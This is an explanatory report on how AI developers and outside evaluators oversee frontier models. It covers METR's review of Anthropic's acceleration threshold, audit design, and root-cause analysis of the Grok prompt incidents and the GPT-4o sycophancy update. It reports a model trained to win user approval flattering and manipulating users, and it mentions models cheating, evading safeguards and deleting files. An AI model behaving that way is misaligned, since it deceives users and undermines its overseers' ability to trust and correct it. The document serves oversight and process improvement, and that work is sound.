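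METR also cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which benchmarks measure best. However, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, so the result does not appear to reflect the evaluators' expectations.

### Why low risk does not settle the threshold question

METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophe and still doubt its conclusion about the threshold, because the two depend on different facts. Research can speed up greatly without causing a disaster. For a disaster to happen, something else must also go wrong, such as a theft or a model that acts against its developer and gets past the safeguards. A company sets an early warning threshold well before that point to have time to prepare.

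Suppose Brackley must build a stronger sandbox once a model can solve 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. It reports that its newest model solves 45%, and concludes that the rule does not apply and the risk is low. An outside evaluator repeats the test with better tools and estimates that the true figure is between 42% and 60%. She agrees that the risk is low, because the model has no network access, but rejects the claim that the rule does not apply. The model causes no harm, but the stronger sandbox takes four months to build, and the next model arrives after three and solves 75%. The threshold was meant to give Brackley time to prepare, and Brackley lost that time by wrongly concluding that the rule did not apply.

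The case also shows why a threshold needs a rule for uncertain evidence. The central estimate of Anthropic's benchmark growth is 1.9, but the interval runs from below a doubling to well above it. The index is only a rough stand-in for the wording of the threshold, and these figures describe October, not July. A company that acts only when it has probably crossed a threshold would not act on this estimate, but one that acts whenever it cannot rule out a crossing would. OpenAI took the second, more cautious approach with Astra in August.

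Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than METR's official wording. She wrote that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Before METR's review came out, thezvi had predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. He wanted companies to honour their thresholds even then.

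### Anthropic's reply and the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report from Anthropic in the coming weeks on how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its policy. In the statement, he did not say whether he thought the July models had crossed the threshold, the point on which METR had questioned the company's judgement.

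The open dispute was about secrecy. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR complained that this made the public rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic was right to make them. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

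The safety argument has some force here, because evidence that a method accelerates research also encourages others to use it. But outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic removed for that reason and how much to protect its business, which was preparing that month to sell shares to the public. Labelling each redaction as "safety" or "commercial" would have helped. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know where some of the gaps are.

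These redactions do not show how the rules for embedded evaluators will work. McCandlish said that the study began well before that arrangement and was separate from it, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the study. METR's six embedded employees have stronger terms, since Anthropic can redact only in categories fixed in advance. But if one of those categories covers training methods broadly enough, the redactions could be much the same.

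An earlier review suggests that a developer's formal rights only partly determine how much evidence is removed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under terms that let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR's team did not change any conclusion during the company's review. But METR's review was fairly light and relied solely on the internal version of the Risk Report, so it probably contained less that Anthropic wanted to hide. The November study had more access and lost far more of its evidence.

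Brackley deals with this by letting a second evaluator, from a different organisation, read the unredacted report. The second evaluator then publishes a one-page statement on whether the hidden evidence supports the first evaluator's conclusions. Readers still have to take the conclusions on trust, but they can rely on two teams' judgement instead of one.

### What the developer still controls

Anthropic chose METR, decides how much METR sees, and can presumably end the arrangement, since it is voluntary. The choice of evaluator alone can determine the result. Suppose five firms could examine Brackley and only two of them would find a particular fault. A firm chosen at random would have a 40% chance of finding it. If Brackley knows the firms' habits and prefers an easy review, it can reduce that chance to zero by choosing one of the other three, without interfering in anyone's work.

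METR doesn't seem to be a lenient reviewer, given what it published in November. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, so it doesn't need any one developer's money. But it accepts access and free use of models from the companies it evaluates, and no donor can replace access to Anthropic's internal data. An evaluator that fears losing that access might soften a finding without being asked.

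Evaluators also become targets for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers therefore have reason to restrict what evaluators take away. Measures under discussion in October included having company employees observe embedded teams and preventing evaluators from working at two developers at once. An employee's presence protects secrets but would defeat the purpose of a private interview.

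The size of the team is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic's second search for break-ins covered roughly 481 million transcripts. If each of the six read one transcript every five minutes for 2,000 hours a year, the team would need more than 3,000 years to read them all. They therefore have to rely on samples and automated searches, and they need to check that Anthropic's search tools do not miss what they are looking for.

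Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss its examiners. Brackley can copy some of these limits by contract. A panel of outside experts chooses its evaluator for a fixed three-year term, and if Brackley ends the contract early, it must publish its reasons with the evaluator's reply.

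### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on what it calls super intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* names them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

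Under the accord, an auditor would naturally examine a company's internal controls. This could mean confirming that the controls exist, checking that staff use them, or testing whether they keep risk acceptable. A company could claim to have kept its promise after only the first and easiest of these checks. Because the accord has no legal force, it does not oblige an auditor to do more.

Illinois requires annual audits from 2028. A legal duty prevents a company from cancelling its audit under financial or competitive pressure, but it does not by itself settle who picks the auditor or how thorough the audit must be. If the standard is the developer's own framework, as in California, a company with a weak framework could still pass.

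The dispute over Anthropic's July models would be a hard case for such an audit. An auditor could easily check whether Anthropic had assessed its models against the threshold and recorded the answer. METR examined whether the answer was right, and needed 11 weeks, unreleased data and specialists in AI research to form a view. If an audit law required only the first check, Anthropic would comply as long as its paperwork was in order. Requiring auditors to judge the answer as well would take people with METR's skills at every large developer, every year.

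Timing also limits the Illinois audits. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the first yearly audits may examine companies whose models already do much of the research. An audit of the previous twelve months would then cover several generations of models, most of which the company had already replaced.

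## Finding the cause of a failure and correcting the process

When an audit or incident exposes a failure, managers are often under pressure to announce a correction within days. They may add an approval step or order more training before anyone knows which part of the process failed. If the correction doesn't address the cause, it takes up staff time and leaves the fault in place.

### Four questions to answer in order

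After every failure, Brackley's internal auditor works through four questions. Nobody may choose a correction until she has answered the first three.

1. What did the process require? She collects the rules as they stood on the day, because people often rewrite them soon after an incident.
2. What did people do? She uses logs and talks to the staff involved. Dekker (2025), in *Now playing*, argues that rules often ignore how complex work is, which creates a gap between the work that managers imagine and the work that staff do. A departure from the rules may therefore have been normal for months.
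3. Would following the process have prevented the harm?
4. Which correction fits these answers?

People easily skip the third question because a broken rule, once found, looks like the cause. Suppose a Brackley model with a valid password deletes a customer's files at 2 a.m. The on-call engineer should have stopped the run within 30 minutes of the alert but took 50, and her manager wants to retrain her. However, the log shows that all the files were gone within five minutes, so stopping the run on time would have saved none of them. Brackley should still find out why she was late, but to prevent this harm it has to limit what the model can delete.

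Hindsight can also distort the answer, because people who know how an incident ended readily believe that a reviewer would have prevented it. To test whether one would have, the auditor mixes the harmful change with nine harmless ones and gives all ten to five reviewers who haven't heard about the incident. If four reject the harmful change, the required review would probably have worked. If only one does, enforcing the review more strictly won't help much.

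If people broke a rule that would have prevented the harm, Brackley has a policy–practice gap and needs to find out why they broke it and what allowed them to. If they followed every rule, it has a means–ends gap, and stricter enforcement would not prevent a repeat. Two failures from the spring of 2025 show the difference.

### The change to Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users' posts on the social network X. Like other chatbots, Grok has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from its developer. Newsday (2025) reported that on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service.

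VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation that someone changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 one morning to make it give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, the person circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes.

The process therefore required a review that did not take place. A competent reviewer who was free to refuse the change would probably have prevented the harm. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, noticed that Grok's answers were nearly identical and concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. If so, a reviewer could have found the fault by trying the new prompt on a few ordinary questions. But xAI did not disclose who made the change or how it got past the review. If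 that person was senior enough to get any change approved, enforcing the review would have achieved little.

xAI announced three corrections:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- A team would work around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

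Only the added checks deal with the bypass. Publication and the response team can shorten the time a bad prompt stays in use, which helps if someone finds another way around the review.

Grok failed again within two months. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code that runs before the bot's own. It said that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. xAI removed that code and restructured the system.

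The checks on prompt changes may have worked as planned in July, since there is no sign that anyone bypassed a review. If someone reviewed the new instruction and the code update, the reviews were too weak, a fault that the May corrections did not address. The new instruction was already public when the posts appeared, so publishing it did not prevent them. The faulty update also stayed live for sixteen hours, which is a long time when a team is on duty day and night, although the worst posts may have come late in that period.

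In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), legislators asked xAI which of the checks promised in May it had put in place. Judging any announced correction requires finding out whether the developer made the changes it promised.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or excessively eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

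Before the launch, OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skill and behaviour | Generally good | None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No reported problem | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions |
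| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It measured approval |

OpenAI had followed its process, and the harm occurred anyway, so this was a means–ends gap.

The process had two faults. First, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Second, expert testers had noticed something wrong, but they could not delay a launch because of their doubts when the numbers looked good.

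The user trial was also a poor check on this update. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial then used thumbs-up ratings again, along with users' preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it. Adding more users would only have made the misleading result look more certain.

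By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and user trials look good. It would let volunteers try a model early in some cases, and would publish known limitations even for small updates.

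The sycophancy tests address a fault OpenAI already knows about. The promise to block launches on testers' judgement could be more useful, because the next problem may be one that nobody has a test for. But it is hard to apply, since some testers will have doubts about almost any model. Suppose Brackley has ten testers, and each has a 10% chance of feeling that a sound model is off. If one objection were enough to block a launch, Brackley would block 65% of its sound models. Requiring three objections would reduce that to 7%, and would still block 83% of models with a fault that each tester has a 40% chance of noticing. These figures assume that the testers judge independently, so Brackley has them write down their opinions before they talk to each other.

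OpenAI published its corrections only a week after the update, so most of them were still plans. In 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests. This is consistent with its promise, but it does not show whether OpenAI would now delay a launch if its testers had doubts when the tests showed no fault.

### Matching the correction to the failure

These two cases need different corrections. Someone at xAI skipped the review, which better tests would not have prevented. OpenAI's staff had run the required tests, so stricter enforcement would not have helped. The table lists eight common failures and how to confirm each one before choosing a correction.

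| Failure | Visible sign | Test that confirms it | Fitting correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing task | Harm comes by a route that nobody was checking | Trace the route and look for a task that should have blocked it | Add a task, with a test that it can fail |
| Missing owner | Each team thought another was responsible | Ask the teams separately who does the task | Name one owner and block the work until the task is done |
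| Owner without authority | The owner saw the problem but had to wait or was overruled | Run a drill and time how long approval takes | Let the owner act without permission |
| Check at the wrong stage | The check finds the problem after the harm | Compare the date of the check with the first date on which harm was possible | Move the check earlier |
| Too little capacity | The queue grows or reviews get shorter | Compare the hours needed with the hours available | Add reviewers, reduce the work or hold it until review |
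| Activity measured in place of effect | The team meets every target and harm still occurs | Plant known faults and count how many the team catches | Set a target for the share of faults caught |
| Rule bypassed | The live system differs from the approved version | Try to make an unapproved change | Make the system refuse such changes, and fix whatever led people to avoid the rule |
| Goal lowered to fit practice | The standard became easier after a bad result | Judge the latest results by the old standard | Restore the old goal, or justify the new one publicly |

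The visible sign of a failure can be misleading about its cause. A reviewer who approves a faulty environment may look careless, but if she had 72 minutes for a two-hour job, she had too little capacity and more training would not help. One incident can also involve several failures. In the GPT-4o update, the process lacked a test for sycophancy, and the expert testers were responsible for their task but had no authority.

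### Blaming a person and fixing only the last fault

xAI had an earlier warning. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. He added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

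Babuschkin thought the system was "working as it should" because xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. He was partly right, since users found the instruction only because the prompts were public. But they found it only after it had affected Grok's answers. Whatever xAI changed after February, in May someone could still alter a prompt without review.

Discipline may be justified when somebody knowingly breaks a rule, but it doesn't remove the opportunity to break it. Brackley's auditor therefore asks whether another employee could still do the same thing. If so, the process needs correcting, even if the person responsible has left.

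A company can also correct its process too narrowly. xAI's checks in May covered changes to the prompt, but xAI traced the July failure to other code. A broader description of the May fault would have been "someone can change Grok's public output before anybody tests the result". That description covers the prompt, the code that supplies Grok with users' posts, and the model itself. But if a description is too broad, the company ends up with rules for work that never posed the risk.

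### Safety clutter

According to Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?*, Drew Rae, Provan and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make the work safer. In their account, clutter arises when organisations do the same thing twice, apply a rule where the risk is absent, or specify a simple precaution in too much detail. Organisations can add a rule after every incident but have few occasions that call for removing one.

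In the talk *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, Provan (2020) described a mine where workers filled in a card about hazards before each job. Managers took the number of completed cards as evidence that the system worked. Provan and the company reviewed about 8,000 cards from one month and found only two that identified a hazard. One worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine, and on the third day he did the job anyway with the machine still broken.

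Clutter also makes useful rules less effective. Provan says some companies that required permits for high-risk jobs began requiring them for every job. Workers had to fill in five or ten times as many permits, got quick at it, and stopped treating the dangerous jobs differently. An AI developer could make the same mistake by requiring a full safety case for every small experiment after one run goes wrong.

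*Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) draws on discussions with 29 experts and about 200 hours of observation at 11 construction sites. It found that clutter usually lies in particular features of an activity, and the rest of the activity may be worthwhile. For example, one work permit needed signatures from four departments, though only one had relevant oversight. The company could keep the permit and drop the other three signatures.

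Raheemy and colleagues distinguish such repairable waste from activities that have no value however well people do them, because the activities rest on a false assumption or no longer fit the work. A field leader told them that after an accident, managers add procedures without asking why the existing ones failed. Another participant said everyone has to repeat training they have already had.

The study did not measure whether the activities prevented injuries or estimate how common clutter is. It recorded what practitioners considered wasteful, and they may not notice the benefit of a check that rarely finds anything. Its findings give a developer useful signs to look for, but they do not prove that a particular check is useless.

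### Testing a correction before relying on it

Provan suggests asking three questions about every safety activity, old or new: what it contributes to safety, what evidence there is for that contribution, and whether the people involved agree that it is needed. Agreement is weaker evidence than a test, but people who see no point in a check may well carry it out carelessly.

Suppose Brackley has its own unreviewed prompt change and makes its launch system refuse any prompt without a reviewer's approval. Before relying on this, the auditor runs four tests:

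- **The original failure.** An engineer repeats the same change in a test copy of the system. The system blocks it.
- **Other routes.** Engineers try an emergency account, an old version of the launch tool, and code that adds text to the prompt after approval. The added text gets through, so Brackley extends the block to the final text that the model receives.
- **Legitimate work.** Staff submit 40 sound changes, including ten urgent ones at night. Three of the urgent ones wait more than four hours, which would tempt people to look for a way around the rule. Brackley adds a night reviewer.
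- **Quality of review.** The auditor hides ten harmful prompts among the sound ones. Reviewers catch only six, so Brackley starts running every new prompt on 200 ordinary questions before anyone approves it.

If Brackley had only repeated the original failure, it would have considered the correction a success. It repeats the other tests after three months because people may find new shortcuts once they are used to the rule.

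OpenAI could similarly test its new sycophancy evaluations by running them on both the withdrawn version of GPT-4o and the version it restored. An evaluation that rated the two about equally would not have prevented the launch. One that clearly separated them would still need to be tested on models with milder or different forms of sycophancy, because its designers already knew what was wrong with the withdrawn version. OpenAI did not report such a comparison in its May 2025 account.

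### When to remove a check

A developer has good reason to remove a check if it no longer guards against a real way harm could happen, or if other checks catch everything it catches. Provan describes a company that required drivers to submit a form with their route and planned breaks. The company later began tracking every vehicle live, but drivers kept filling in the form until he asked why.

A safety process that looks useless can still serve a purpose. Managers at a mine in Papua New Guinea wanted to abolish their hazard cards because they were in English, which most workers did not speak. Provan looked at how people used the cards and found that before each job, a supervisor sat down with ten or twelve workers, asked each one about the risks, and wrote down the answers. He called it the best such conversation he had seen in 20 years. If the managers had removed the cards without checking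 how they were used, they might have ended these conversations too.

A record of catching nothing is also weak evidence that a check is useless, so it helps to test the check with planted faults. Suppose a manager at Brackley spends 20 hours a week signing off every repaired RL environment after a reviewer has approved it. The auditor plants 60 faults, and the manager catches none that the reviewer missed. Brackley can then be 95% confident that the sign-off uniquely catches fewer than 5% of such faults. If 50 real faults arrive each week, the sign-off could still be catching two or three that the reviewer misses. In the same 20 hours, the manager could instead review ten flagged environments, about five of which would have real faults. Brackley would therefore catch more faults by moving her time to flagged environments, provided that the planted faults resemble real ones. The change would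 be worthwhile if the faults missed without the sign-off are no more dangerous than the ones she would catch instead.

In a three-month trial, Brackley drops the sign-off for a randomly chosen half of the teams. The auditor continues to plant faults in both halves, because real incidents would be too rare to show a difference in that time. Brackley agrees beforehand how large a fall in the catch rate would end the trial.

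Some evidence suggests that removing safety clutter can help. Provan reports that in experiments with control groups, workers voluntarily took more safety precautions and complied better with the rules that remained, though he runs a safety consultancy and gave no figures in his talk. The Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity through safety decluttering* describes a study of routine, repetitive work at the utility Logan Water, where removing clutter improved productivity, workmanship and communication about safety.

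These results may not apply to AI developers, because experienced crews doing routine work can often see a hazard for themselves, whereas an engineer cannot see that a model has learned to cheat. Even in healthcare, research on removing safety practices is limited. In a preliminary review, Shamsan (2025) screened 14,047 articles and included only 29. The practices most often removed were ones that national guidelines already recommended reducing. RMIT's *Decluttering occupational health and safety management systems* warns that removing clutter is risky without evidence about unintended consequences.

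Brackley starts its removal trials with duplicate approvals and reports that nobody reads. It does not run them on a safeguard that is the only barrier to severe harm, such as isolating a model with dangerous cyber skills. If that safeguard seems too expensive, Brackley first builds a replacement and shows that it withstands the same attacks.
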